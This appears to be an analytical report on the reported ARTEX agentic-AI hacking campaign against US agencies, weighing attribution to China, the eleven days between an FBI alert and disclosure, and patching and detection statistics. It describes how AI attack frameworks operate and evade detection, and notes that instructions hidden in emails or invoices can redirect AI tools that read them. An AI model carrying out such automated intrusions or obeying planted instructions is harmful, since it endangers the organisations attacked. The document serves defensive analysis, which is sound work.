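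However, the method identifies only a time zone, and China shares its time zone with Taiwan, Singapore, the Philippines and part of Australia. It also does little to rule out the other groups that Microsoft has seen using ARTEX. North Korea is one hour ahead of China, so a nine-to-five day in Pyongyang runs from eight to four in Beijing time, which would look much like a Chinese working day. One of the criminal gangs that Microsoft tracks is based in Cambodia, which is one hour behind China. The finding does more to rule out an attacker in Europe or the Americas.

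ARTEX complicates the method further because an agent can run overnight. An operator could set it a task in the evening and read the results the next morning, so the timing of its requests would show little about the operator's working hours. The times when somebody logged in to the server, started a task or changed a setting would be more useful.

The finding also depends on how well SpyCloud tied that server to the breaches, and "appeared to be renting" is a cautious phrase. If the server belonged to a group that had attacked only one of the three agencies, the working hours are evidence about that breach and not the other two.

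Other companies' research makes the officials' conclusion more plausible but is not direct evidence for it. CrowdStrike had tied the October campaign against more than 200 organisations to the China-connected group it calls Vapor Panda. IANS reports that the targets included foreign ministries on several continents and American defence companies and think tanks. So at least one group linked to China was already using ARTEX to spy on governments. The officials' term, "China-affiliated", could cover such a group, the Ministry of State Security, the military, or one of the contractors that both hire.

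### Why ARTEX is weak evidence of who used it

A Chinese engineer wrote ARTEX, but its use in an attack is only weak evidence that the attackers were Chinese. Anyone could download the program from July to October, and the many surviving copies work just as well outside China. If Penhallow Tiles found traces of ARTEX on its ordering portal, it would learn something about the intruder's software but almost nothing about the intruder's nationality.

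The value of the clue depends on how much more often Chinese groups use ARTEX than everyone else does. Suppose investigators start with a 50% probability that a Chinese state group carried out a breach, and that such groups use ARTEX in 40% of their intrusions while all the other plausible suspects use it in 20% of theirs. Finding ARTEX then raises the probability to about 67%. If the other suspects use it just as often, the probability stays at 50%, so the clue loses value as a tool spreads. These percentages are invented because nobody has published real ones.

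By December ARTEX had spread widely. YAC News reports that the users Microsoft has tracked include two Chinese state groups, two North Korean ones and two criminal gangs. ThreatRoundup, citing the trade site The Hacker News, reports that a search of data collected between 1 June and 24 November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX consoles. Of these, 7,596, or about nine in ten, first appeared after the developer removed the program. Researchers and professional testers ran some of the consoles. The total covers nearly six months and includes consoles that have since disappeared, so it isn't comparable with Censys's count from early November.

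Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, made the best case for giving the clue some weight, telling the Times that when a better hacking tool appears, China's security services are "often some of the first hackers to deploy it". That would have been a useful reason to suspect them in August, when few people had heard of ARTEX, but it was less useful by late November, after the program had been in the news for weeks. Nobody has published the date of the intrusion, so outsiders can't tell which situation applies.

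ARTEX is free and its author is Chinese, so attackers could also use it to appear Chinese. There is no public sign that anyone did this at the CIA, and investigators with other forensic details would not have relied on the tool alone. The use of ARTEX in all three attacks is only a modest reason to suspect the same attacker, because thousands of people have the tool. The New York Post, as quoted by Inquisitr, overstated its significance by calling it a major sign of Chinese involvement.

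### China's response and other doubts

Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told the Times that Beijing opposed spreading disinformation for political purposes and "the use of cybersecurity issues to smear China". Liu also called for countries to work together on new rules for AI and cybersecurity. In the quoted remarks, Liu rejected the accusation in general terms and didn't discuss the intelligence system or any of the evidence. Beijing routinely denies such allegations, as AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) notes, so this denial is little help in judging whether the accusation is true.

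The officials and researchers who spoke to the Times did not know how far the intruders had got in each case. The Free Press Journal's *China-Linked Hackers Suspected Of Using AI-Powered Artex Tool To Breach FBI, CIA* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the breaches differed from the opportunistic probing seen in earlier Chinese campaigns. If they were also opportunistic, the intruders may have tried hundreds of organisations, got into a few that had left systems exposed, and discovered only afterwards that one of them was used by the CIA. That would weaken the argument based on the choice of targets, since the hackers would not have chosen these agencies in particular.

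Officials and specialists also found it unusual for Chinese operators to carry out so many successful intrusions at once. They attributed this to AI, which most likely let the hackers complete several break-ins in quick succession. That explanation is reasonable, given what CrowdStrike and Microsoft had seen ARTEX do. But the unusual pattern could also suggest that more than one group was involved, or that Chinese operators were not responsible, and the officials' public comments don't explain how they ruled out those possibilities.

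President Trump made his best-known remark on the subject, "We spy on China; they spy on us", in a Fox News interview shortly before a November summit with President Xi Jinping. Some later articles placed the remark beside the December attribution as if Trump were responding to it. The White House did not immediately respond to Reuters on 4 December, and CISA declined to comment.

Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said the news was "a call to action" and urged the administration to rebuild CISA. AsiaOne reports that the agency had lost staff to job cuts and gone nearly two years without a Senate-confirmed leader.

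### The other government breaches

The FBI and Agriculture Department cases both became public on 20 November, four days before the intelligence breach was disclosed. People briefed on the FBI's case told CNN that the bureau was investigating an apparent breach of the National Crime Information Center. Trump later said of it, "it's not good. I don't like that." The FBI had made no public statement about the database by 4 December, according to YAC News.

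The Agriculture Department was more open, confirming that a cyber threat had forced offline the applications it uses to pay farmers. The claims about ARTEX and China came later, from unnamed people.

A third case, at the Treasury, has no reported connection to ARTEX and isn't among the Times's three cases. The department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, took systems offline after a cyber incident. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) lists the Treasury, Defense, Transportation and Justice departments and the federal courts as having disclosed breaches in recent weeks. These breaches may not all have involved the same tool or country.

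| System | What became public | Link to ARTEX | Link to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis system | News organisations reported the breach on 24 November | Investigators believed it, according to unnamed sources | Officials "quite confident", in Inquisitr's words |
| FBI's National Crime Information Center | CNN reported an apparent breach on 20 November | Likely, according to some unnamed officials and experts | Likely, according to the same people |
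| Agriculture Department's farm payments | The department confirmed a cyber threat on 20 November | Likely, according to some unnamed officials and experts | Likely, according to the same people |
| Treasury's FinCEN | Greig listed it on 1 December among recent incidents | None reported | None reported |

Two December reports suggest when the CIA intrusion happened, but neither gives a day. Inquisitr repeats The Independent's statement that hackers broke into the CIA shortly after an attack on the FBI in late November, and YAC News places all three breaches in November. The public learned of the FBI's breach shortly before the CIA's, so The Independent was probably describing the order in which the breaches became public.

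### CISA's guidance on AI attack tools

Before the Times published its article, CISA had said that attackers were using AI tools against federal agencies. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) is dated 30 November, and subscribers received it the next morning. CISA uses the term "agentic offensive framework" for a program like ARTEX. The guidance lists ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI.

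CISA said it had "observed and responded to numerous incidents" involving these tools in the United States, at federal civilian agencies, at state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and at organisations that run critical infrastructure. This statement is better evidence than an anonymous official's belief that attackers were using such tools against the federal government, because it came from a named agency describing its own experience.

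CISA did not say how many of the incidents were at federal agencies, how many involved ARTEX rather than one of the other tools, or how many were successful break-ins. A spokesperson declined to tell Greig how many federal agencies were affected. By comparison, Switzerland's national cybersecurity centre had confirmed five attacks involving AI agents, according to ThreatRoundup.

CISA also didn't name any victims. The incidents in its guidance may not include the breach of the intelligence agencies' system, because that was probably a national security system and so outside CISA's usual responsibilities. The guidance therefore doesn't confirm what the Times's sources said about the CIA.

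CISA's main message was that these tools do not change attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they exploit. They let attackers try more organisations, and more ways into each one, in the same amount of time. Its advice was accordingly familiar:

- Put fewer systems on the internet, install security updates promptly, and divide networks so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach another.
- Require a second proof of identity at login, of a kind that a fake website can't steal.
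- Send logs to a separate, protected system, and watch for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic.
- Write and rehearse a plan for an AI-driven attack, and decide in advance who may take approved steps to contain it.

The first item includes patching, which the techniques in the FBI's November warning had made less prominent. Most of the mistakes on the FBI's list, such as forgotten passwords and excessive permissions, can't be fixed with a patch. According to Constantin's summary, the Times says that ARTEX typically bombards targets with exploits for known flaws they haven't fixed. Both descriptions can be true of a program that tries whatever might work, and an organisation that reads only one could neglect either patching or the mistakes that patches can't fix.

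CISA referred readers to an existing binding operational directive that sets out which security updates to install first. The rest of the guidance was optional.

Canada's cybersecurity agency, which contributed to the guidance, said it had dealt with incidents in which attackers gained privileged access to cloud systems less than three hours after selecting a target, according to Greig. This may be a second source for the figure that the FBI took from Microsoft, but the wording is so similar that the Canadians may have been describing victims of the same campaign.

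On 1 December the FBI's director, Kash Patel, promoted a six-step programme called Countershift. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) describes it as a way to strengthen resilience and keep essential services running. Patel said one aim was to "streamline reporting", so that reports of possible intrusions reach people who can respond immediately.

### The FBI's notice of 5 December

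The day after the Times article, a Saturday, the FBI published its PSA on AI-driven attacks as an update to the November alert.

| | Alert of 13 November | Notice of 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | ARTEX | ARTEX and other AI attack frameworks |
| Earliest activity | At least August | At least October |
| Targets | Ten sectors, including government | Several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement |
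| New material for defenders | Techniques by stage, network addresses, signs of AI model use | About 100 network addresses, traces specific to ARTEX, descriptions of attackers' scripts |
| Containment | Act urgently, without waiting to save every record | Revoke credentials and isolate systems automatically |
| Government victims named | None | None |

The FBI now called ARTEX "one example of a broader shift" towards largely automated attacks. This change was sensible. CISA had just named five such tools and Unit 42 had been reporting attacks with Cairn for weeks, so an organisation that could recognise only ARTEX would have missed the others.

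"At least October" gives only the latest date the activity could have started, so it is consistent with the FBI's November statement that attackers were using ARTEX by August. The phrase probably refers to the particular campaigns from which the FBI drew its new indicators. It doesn't show when the intrusion at the intelligence agencies happened.

Law enforcement is probably the most noticeable addition, because it came about two weeks after the news about the FBI's own database. The FBI did not explain the addition, and since the campaigns were global, "law enforcement" could refer to foreign police forces, an American sheriff's office, or the National Crime Information Center. The notice's account of the attacks doesn't mention the CIA, the intelligence agencies' system or the FBI's database. ThreatRoundup also found that the FBI named no victims and gave no number of incidents.

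Some of the new indicators concern ARTEX itself. Its requests to a website may include the word "artex" in the label that identifies the visiting software, its files may have similar names numbered in sequence, and it may create accounts within seconds of each other. The FBI warned that attackers may change or fake the label after their initial reconnaissance, so a search for the word will find only those who leave it in place. Rapid account creation is harder to disguise, because slowing it down would give up some of the tool's advantage.

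The FBI also described scripts on the attackers' servers that tested login pages, tried common passwords through intermediary computers and examined email servers' sign-in systems. The attackers' servers also held saved replies from websites that had denied them access. Someone had evidently seen inside these servers, as CrowdStrike had in the South Korean case.

The FBI's advice on containment went further than CISA's. CISA wanted organisations to designate people who could take approved steps during an attack, while the FBI wanted the most important steps to happen automatically, with a person reviewing them afterwards. At Penhallow Tiles, a system set up this way might disable the contractor's old account as soon as the account showed unusual activity, and staff would find out in the morning. The protection depends on the system recognising the intrusion in time.

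The FBI also told organisations to first fix weaknesses that lead to critical systems, even when a standard severity list ranks other flaws higher. Penhallow's maintenance account connected a neglected portal to the customer records, though it might rank low on such a list. For the accounts that programs use, the FBI recommended replacing permanent credentials with ones that expire quickly and permit only a specific task.

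The FBI also recommended that organisations prevent any internal system that reads outside material from making payments, altering records or changing settings without a person's approval. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or an invoice, and an AI tool that reads the document may follow them.

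## What the eleven days measure

The eleven days run from the publication of the FBI's advisory to the publication of the breach report. Bureau of AI's catalogue correctly says the breach was "publicly reported 11 days after an FBI advisory". The New York Times could have got the story a week earlier or a month later without any change in what the intruders did.

Measuring the time from warning to compromise requires an intrusion date, and nobody had published one by 6 December. Constantin reported that day that officials had become more certain who was responsible, but not when the intruders got in. Even the December reports that put the breach in November don't establish whether it came before or after the alert, because the first twelve days of that month preceded the alert.

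Investigators probably know at least roughly when the breach happened, because a system's records often show this, but they had not shared the date. When Newsweek asked the FBI about the breach on 24 November, officials referred the question to the CIA, which did not immediately respond, according to Backus and Miller.

### Three possible orders of events

The agencies must have found the breach before the Times reported it on the afternoon of 24 November. That leaves three possible orders for the break-in, its discovery and the FBI's alert.

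| Order of events | What the alert could have done | Warning-to-compromise gap |
|---|---|---|
| Entry and discovery both before 13 November | Nothing to prevent or reveal the breach | None |
| Entry before 13 November, discovery after | Help the agencies detect the intruders | None |
| Entry and discovery both after 13 November | Help the agencies keep the intruders out, or detect them sooner | Eleven days at most |

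Suppose the intruders got in on 20 October and the agencies found them on 5 November. The eleven days would then be the last part of a nineteen-day wait between discovery and disclosure, and the alert would have been useful only for the clean-up, for example by prompting an administrator to look for a second account the intruders had left behind. The breach could also have informed the alert. The FBI doesn't give sources for the techniques it lists, so this breach could have been one of the cases behind them, although there is no public evidence that it was.

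If the intruders got in on 20 October but the agencies found them on 17 November, the alert could not have kept them out, but it may have led to their discovery. An administrator might have read the FBI's list over the weekend, searched the old sign-in records and found a login that nobody could explain. In that case the short interval would be a success for the FBI, although the headlines would be the same. An alarm could also have gone off without the alert, since ARTEX makes a lot of noise on a network.

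How much the alert could have helped with detection is debatable. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*, reports Amazon executives' view that attackers can move quickly and blend in, even when their tools leave recognisable traces. Someone watching a busy network live may miss traces that could be found later, with more time to search the records. The FBI did not publish some of its most recognisable clues to ARTEX, such as the label containing the program's name, until 5 December, after the agencies had found the breach. Those clues could have helped the agencies detect it only if the FBI had shared them privately beforehand.

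Detection also can't undo what an intruder has already done. Some ARTEX users gained privileged access in under three hours, so one who entered on the morning of 12 November could have had it before the FBI issued its alert. Finding that intruder on 17 November would still have been worthwhile, because an intruder learns much less from a few days of analysts' searches than from several months of them.

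There was a gap between warning and compromise only if the intruders got in after the alert. In that case, the gap must have been shorter than eleven days, because somebody had to notice the intrusion and tell reporters before the Times could publish. If the intruders got in on Wednesday 18 November, for example, the gap was five days. The FBI published the alert on a Friday, and there were only six full working days between the alert and the article.

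The Agriculture Department's breach comes closer to giving a measurable gap between the FBI's warning and a break-in. According to Xinhua, NBC News reported on Friday 20 November that hackers had attacked the department earlier that week and got into the system it uses to pay farmers. Some unnamed officials and experts think the hackers probably used ARTEX. If they first got in that week, they did so no more than a week after the FBI's alert. But The Straits Times says the department "discovered" the incident that week, so the hackers may already have been inside for some time. The available reports don't establish whether the warning came before the break-in.

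"Entry" may not be a single moment either. Someone could buy the contractor's password for Penhallow's portal in September, check in October that it works, and wait until 15 November to use it in an ARTEX attack. The FBI's alert would come too late to prevent the password's theft but early enough for Penhallow to cancel it. One investigator might date this intrusion to October and another to November, and only the November date would leave a gap after the alert. A published date for the intelligence breach would therefore be much more useful with an explanation of what happened that day.

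### The intervals that are known

Several other intervals can be calculated, and they are more informative about how quickly the FBI warned people.

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| First known malicious use of ARTEX, some time in August | FBI alert, 13 November | 74 to 104 |
| CrowdStrike's report on South Korea, 7 October | FBI alert, 13 November | 37 |
| Removal of ARTEX from GitHub, 8 October | FBI alert, 13 November | 36 |
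| FBI alert, 13 November | Disclosure of the intelligence breach, 24 November | 11 |
| FBI alert, 13 November | FBI notice, 5 December | 22 |

Attackers had a head start of roughly 74 days if they began on 31 August, or 104 if they began on 1 August. The FBI says "at least August", which allows for an earlier start, but if Greig is right that the developer released ARTEX in August, 104 days is the maximum.

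The FBI may not be responsible for all of this delay. The bureau wrote in November that the attacks had begun by August, but it may have learned this only in October, when companies began publishing what they had found in old records. The FBI's delay should be measured from when it first had enough information for a useful warning, and that date isn't public.

The delay can't reasonably be counted from much later than 7 October, when CrowdStrike described the attacks on South Korean financial firms. The FBI published its alert 37 days after that. Some of the delay improved the alert, which includes Microsoft's findings from 21 October and a count of exposed consoles from early November. But administrators could have started looking for forgotten portals without that count. The FBI could have published a cruder alert in mid-October and added the details later, as it did with its December notice.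 An earlier alert would have carried a greater risk of mistakes, and even the November version needed a correction.

The 36 days between the developer's removal of ARTEX and the FBI's alert were a bad time to wait, because the program was spreading. The Hacker News reported the new consoles in *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). If they had appeared at a steady rate over the 47 days from the removal to 24 November, when the researchers' data ended, about 5,800 would have been online at some point before the alert, though the true rate was surely uneven. An earlier alert would have given defenders more time to prepare, but it would probably not have reduced the number of consoles, since a warning doesn't stop anyone from installing a free program.

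After the FBI's November alert, defenders waited 22 days for the bureau's next public update, though CISA published its own guidance on the 17th day. The wait matters most to organisations that searched their records in November and found nothing, because in December they had new clues and a good reason to search again. The December notice came eleven days after the Times disclosed the intelligence breach, and the disclosure had come eleven days after the alert, but this timing doesn't show that the FBI was reacting to the breach.

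### Whether the alert foresaw the breach

Eleven days after the FBI warned about the ARTEX hacking tool, the public learned that hackers had reportedly used it against the CIA. This timing doesn't show that the FBI foresaw the attack. Nobody has established that the intruders got in after the alert on 13 November, and the alert gave no sign that the FBI had reason to expect this attack in particular.

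There is also a good chance that some notable ARTEX breach would have become public around that time anyway. Researchers had already linked the tool to "scores of attacks on businesses worldwide", according to The Straits Times. On 18 November, six days before the disclosure, Sabin described organisations as "inundated" with attacks.

A single group could produce many victims. Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, reports that the espionage group Vapor Panda compromised 140 sensitive targets in eleven days, out of more than 200 it targeted in at least 14 countries. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports confirmed activity after the break-in at only nine organisations in the same campaign. Both figures could be right if the agents broke into many organisations and the hackers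 followed up in only a few, or if investigators could confirm only a few. Even nine breaches by one group in eleven days is a lot, and any of them might later reach the news.

A breach disclosure could easily follow the warning within eleven days by coincidence. Suppose that notable ARTEX breaches become public at random, once every 14 days on average. The chance of seeing none in eleven days is e^(−11/14), or about 46%, so the chance of seeing at least one is about 54%. The 14-day rate is an illustration, not an estimate, and the result depends heavily on it. At one disclosure a week the chance is 79%, and at one every 30 days it is 31%.

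Fourteen days is a plausible assumption, though. Between 7 October and the FBI's alert, the public learned of ARTEX attacks involving the South Korean banks, ConnectWise and Barracuda, which is about one every twelve days. The rate would be lower under a stricter definition of "notable" and higher if smaller companies were included.

The assumption that disclosures arrive independently is harder to defend. Three breaches of federal systems became public in the eleven days, and unnamed officials later connected all three with ARTEX. At one disclosure every 14 days, the chance of three or more in eleven days is under 5%, so either the true rate was higher by late November or the disclosures were related. The "explosive growth" that McCarthy and Ramati saw in the three weeks before 23 November would, if real, support a higher rate. The same hackers may also have been behind more than one of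 the breaches, and reporters start asking other agencies about breaches once one is in the news. Each of these explanations makes another disclosure more likely, even if the FBI foresaw nothing.

The relevant chance is that of any breach coming to light that would have seemed remarkable so soon after the FBI's alert, because nobody chose the CIA as the test before the event. If the victim had been the Treasury or a large hospital group, people would have counted the days to that disclosure instead. A breach at the CIA is much rarer than one at a backup company, and if one came to light once a year, the chance of one in any given eleven days would be only 3%. The chance for all remarkable breaches together is much higher than that.

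The alert and the breach may still share a cause. The FBI issued its warning because attackers were using ARTEX widely, and wide use also leads to more breaches. The FBI could therefore have been right to issue the warning without knowing which organizations would be breached.

### A failure to act or a late warning

People who see the eleven days as a scandal can blame the agencies for failing to act on a clear warning, or the FBI for publishing the warning too late to help.

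CrowdStrike and other companies had been warning about ARTEX for weeks before the November alert, so the case against the agencies doesn't rest on that alert alone. On 8 October, the FBI and its partners also published a joint advisory on Chinese government-linked hackers. It was not about ARTEX, but its intended readers included government, and it recommended turning off unused services, installing updates and requiring a second proof of identity at login. An organisation that had taken all these steps by November would have been harder to break into with ARTEX too.

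To show that the agencies failed to act on the FBI's alert, investigators would need an intrusion date long enough after 13 November for the people who ran the system to respond, a record that those operators had received the alert, and evidence that the intruders used a weakness it described and that the operators could have fixed in time. An email forwarding the alert on 16 November and an obvious administrator password still in use on the 20th would be damning. Even with the same dates, the operators would be much less to blame if the intruders used a flaw that nobody knew about or came in through a supplier that the operators had no power to inspect. ThreatRoundup noted the day after the disclosure that nobody had published how the intruders got in.

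To fault the FBI, critics would have to show that the intrusion happened before 13 November and that the bureau could have published a useful warning before then, perhaps by citing dated case files or an early draft of the alert. The intrusion date matters because in August the FBI may have known no more about ARTEX than anyone else, while by the end of October it had at least the companies' published reports to work from. Critics would also need some reason to think that an earlier alert would have changed what the operators did, which is difficult to show if the operators had already ignored the reports from CrowdStrike and Microsoft.

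Both criticisms could be fair. If the intruders got in on 3 November, the FBI's alert came ten days too late for this system, and its operators had also had nearly four weeks of public reports about ARTEX. But the criticisms could also be unfair, for example if investigators were wrong that the hackers used ARTEX.

If the FBI warned the other intelligence agencies privately, the system's operators should be judged from the day they first heard about ARTEX from anyone, which could be weeks before 13 November. A private warning in October would weaken the complaint that the FBI was late and make any failure by the operators harder to excuse.

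## How quickly a warning can become protection

An administrator who read the FBI's alert on 13 November had eleven days before the CIA breach became public. In that time, an organisation can change a password it knows is weak, but it usually can't fix even one well-known software flaw on all its machines.

### How long repairs take

CISA keeps a public list of flaws that attackers have already exploited. These flaws are clearly dangerous, so the speed at which organisations fix them is a fair guide to how they respond to a clear warning. The telecoms company Verizon measures this speed in its annual report on data breaches, and CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* gives the results for 2025. The more than 13,000 organisations studied fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws, and the median time to fully patch a flaw was 43 days.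 An organisation that started on the day of the FBI's alert and took 43 days would finish on 26 December.

The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) uses them to count individual copies of a flaw across the affected systems. Of these copies, 35% were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw. Yet the median time from detecting a copy to closing it was nine days, much shorter than the 43 days given earlier. The two figures probably differ because the nine-day figure covers single copies and the 43-day figure covers all of an organisation's copies together. Penhallow Tiles might patch most of its laptops within nine days, then need another month to find the last one in a warehouse.

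| Measure | Previous year | 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed flaws that organisations fixed completely | 38% | 26% | CyberScoop |
| Median time to patch a flaw completely | 32 days | 43 days | CyberScoop |
| Median number of listed flaws an organisation had to patch | 11 | 16 | CyberScoop |
| Copies still open 28 days after listing | 27% | 35% | Abbasi |
| Copies fixed before CISA listed the flaw | 16.6% | 12.1% | Abbasi |

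Even the best organisations patch at most 30–40% of known exploited flaws within the first week, according to a summary of Verizon's report by the password-manager company Passwork. An organisation that had patched half of them in eleven days would be doing well.

Qualys's records contain 527 million copies of listed flaws for 2025, nearly eight times as many as four years earlier, though some of that growth could come from Qualys scanning more machines. Organisations also closed more copies in 2025 than in any previous year. Abbasi argues that no amount of extra staff will close the gap and that organisations need automated repair, which Qualys sells. Verizon suggests more cautiously that the data may show a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on how fast any process can go when people must review and approve each change.

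If there is such a limit, it applies to patching and not to every kind of protection. CISA's SolarWinds order gave agencies only until noon the next day, and switching something off needs much less testing than changing it. Stevens (2026), in *AI-accelerated attacks demand mitigation now, patching later*, reports similar advice from Amazon's cloud business and the security company Miggo, who say that AI has enabled attackers to exploit a flaw within hours. Mitigation means making a weakness harder to reach or use while it still exists. Penhallow could restrict its ordering portal to suppliers' known network addresses in an afternoon and repair the portal later, although this would inconvenience a few suppliers who work from home.

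Verizon's figures also come from a slightly easier period for defenders. Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches* notes that Verizon gathered its data before Anthropic released Claude Mythos, an AI model that disrupted the security industry. The study covers a year of breaches ending in October 2025, about nine months before ARTEX appeared.

### How soon attackers arrive

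Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, publishes yearly statistics from its own investigations. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that attackers began exploiting flaws, on average, seven days before the maker released a patch.

The figure is a mean, so a few very early attacks can pull it down. Suppose attackers exploit one flaw five days after its patch, another ten days after, and a third 36 days before. The mean is minus seven days, although an administrator who patched quickly could have prevented two of the three attacks. The figure therefore shows that even immediate patching would have come too late for a good number of victims, but not that a typical flaw is exploited a week before its patch.

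Mandiant also measures dwell time, the time an intruder is inside a network before anyone notices. The median in 2025 was 14 days, up from 11 the year before, and the 2025 median for espionage was 122 days. Google Cloud says the statistics come from investigations of targeted attacks in 2025. They therefore overrepresent organisations with trouble serious enough to call in Mandiant.

If the intruders got in after the FBI's alert, the agencies found them in under eleven days, which is faster than the median victim in Mandiant's cases and far faster than the median victim of espionage. This makes an intrusion before 13 November slightly more likely. The evidence is weak because ARTEX is easier to detect than the methods spies used in 2025, and a vigilant administrator may have been looking for it.

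When dwell times are long, a late warning can also arrive after the logs of a break-in have been deleted. Kutscher notes that organisations commonly keep their logs for 90 days. On 13 November, a 90-day log went back to 15 August. By 5 December, when the FBI published its most recognisable clues to ARTEX, the same log began on 6 September, and any trace of an August break-in had gone. An organisation that copied its old logs in November, even without knowing what to look for, could still search them for the December clues.

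### One flaw or a tool that tries many

Verizon found that attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of breaches where the entry point was known, and Mandiant's figure is 32%. In the rest, they used other methods, such as a stolen password or a persuasive phone call.

A warning about a single flaw names the product and the affected versions. An administrator checks whether the organisation has the product, installs the patch, and can then show a manager that the job is done. The response to a warning about ARTEX has no such end point, because the tool's agents look for any flaw in a system.

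Suppose Penhallow has ten weaknesses, any one of which would let an intruder in, and its staff have a 90% chance of fixing each before the agents arrive. If the chances are independent, the staff fix all ten only 35% of the time (0.9^10). An agent that tries all ten gets in the other 65% of the time. With a single weakness, the risk would be 10%.

Real organisations are usually better off than this, because an intruder seldom reaches their target through one weakness alone. If Penhallow had removed the maintenance account's unneeded rights, the customer records would have been much safer, even with its other mistakes. An organisation with only a few days can't fix everything, but it may be able to break the most dangerous chain of weaknesses, as the FBI advised in December.

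This kind of work also stays useful longer than a patch. Removing an account's unnecessary rights helps against ARTEX, Cairn and a patient human attacker, and will still help when today's tools are out of date.

### Three attacks with known dates

Bloomberg's *Hackers Used AI to Breach 600 Firewalls in Weeks, Amazon Says* (2026) reports that a small group, or possibly one person, used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in dozens of countries over about five weeks before 20 February 2026. Amazon published its research after the attack, so the owners of those firewalls could use it only to find and remove the intruders. Everyone else received an advance warning with an easy remedy, because the hackers had relied on simple passwords and logins that didn't require a second proof of identity. Owners could have fixed these weaknesses at any time, and security professionals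 had been telling them to for years.

Public warnings came before and after the ConnectWise compromise began. CrowdStrike described ARTEX's use against South Korean financial firms on 7 October 2026, and Storm-0940 began targeting ConnectWise with AI agents eight days later, on 15 October. No one can yet measure the equivalent gap for the intelligence agencies. ConnectWise, a backup company, had little reason to read a report about Korean banks as a warning about itself. CrowdStrike's report was also too general for the company to know what to fix, and Microsoft published its much more specific findings on 21 October, after the damage had begun.

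The third attack happened too quickly for a warning to stop it. On 28 November 2025 attackers found login details in publicly accessible cloud storage and used AI to help them gain administrator powers. Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* (2026) reports that they moved through 19 identities to hide among ordinary users. The security company Sysdig detected the attack. There was no patch to install, and even an accurate alert published as the attackers logged in would not have been acted on within eight minutes. The victim's best chance was to remove the exposed login details before the attack.

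Of the three, the firewall case is the most encouraging for a general alert like the FBI's. Such an alert is most useful to organisations that attackers haven't reached yet and that have a weakness simple enough to fix within a week. Eleven days can be plenty of time for them but no help to others.

### Telling the victim directly

CISA has tried warning victims directly on a large scale. In late 2022 it began contacting organisations that seemed about to suffer a ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment. It announced the scheme on 23 March 2023.

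The scheme depends on the delay between criminals entering a network and encrypting it, which is usually between hours and days, according to Security Affairs' *CISA announced the Pre-Ransomware Notifications initiative*. CISA's *JCDC Cultivates Pre-Ransomware Notification Capability* (2023) credits researchers, infrastructure providers and threat intelligence companies with helping to build the scheme. They can see signs of an attack from outside, perhaps because a victim's computer has contacted a known criminal server. They tip off CISA, which contacts the victim.

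A direct notice can be far more specific than an alert. OODA Loop describes a related CISA scheme in which regional staff phone or email organisations that have vulnerable equipment. They give the make and model of the device, its network address, how CISA found it and how to reduce the risk, so the recipient doesn't have to work out whether the message applies.

Romans, in *Getting Ahead of the Ransomware Epidemic*, said CISA's pre-ransomware notification scheme was already reducing harm. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA had notified 60 organisations in the first months of 2023, and that many of them had removed the intruders before any encryption or theft. DeGrazia, in *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You*, said CISA later sent more than 4,300 notices in total, potentially preventing an estimated $9 billion in damage.

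The $9 billion works out to about $2.1 million per notice. That estimate is less certain than the count of notices because it depends on guesses about what would have happened without them. Some recipients would have caught the intruders themselves, and some of the criminals would have given up or failed. If the true saving were a tenth as large, it would still average about $210,000 for each phone call and the work behind it.

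The scheme's lead, David Stern, resigned on 19 December 2025 after refusing a forced move to the disaster agency FEMA in Boston, according to four people cited in Rankiteo's *CISA loses key employee behind early ransomware warnings* (2025). The following month Patel, in *CISA's Ransomware Early Warning Program Lost Its Architect*, put CISA's vacancy rate at 40% and told companies to stop relying on government early warnings. Neither account says the notices had stopped, but the scheme depends on trust and telephone calls, so losing the person researchers were used to calling could weaken it. It is unclear whether the scheme recovered during 2026.

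A similar service for ARTEX would have to work faster. Some ARTEX intrusions reached privileged access in under three hours, so a call on Monday about a Saturday break-in might come after the intruder had copied everything of value. A call that late could still do a lot of good against spies, who often want to keep their access. If an espionage group would otherwise go unnoticed for 122 days, a call on the third day spares the victim nearly four months of spying.

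Careless ARTEX users might even make this easier, since investigators could use a target list left open on a server, as in the South Korean case, to work out whom to phone. Many victims need that call. Mandiant found that 52% of organisations first detected an intrusion themselves, up from 43% the year before, but nearly half still learned of it from someone else, such as a government agency, a supplier or the attacker demanding money.

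### Speed against stealth

The speed of tools like ARTEX helps defenders because it makes attacks easier to notice. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes an intrusion with another of the tools on CISA's list. The program sent 56 requests to Amazon's cloud service in 141 milliseconds, faster than any human could type them. Elastic, a company that sells software for searching logs, used the records of the attack to build two rules for detecting others like it.

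The whole intrusion in Elastic's case lasted 16 days and involved four accounts. An attack can therefore move extremely fast from one step to the next and still last longer than the eleven days between the FBI's alert and the disclosure. Someone watching the right log would have had plenty of time to notice the intrusion.

Ordinary software can also be fast. A company's backup program, for example, may send hundreds of requests a second every night. Speed is a useful signal when it is unusual for the account, such as when a bookkeeper's account suddenly lists every user in the company. To spot this, the organisation must already know what the account normally does. Kutscher recommends comparing activity with normal behaviour over relying on fixed indicators like network addresses.

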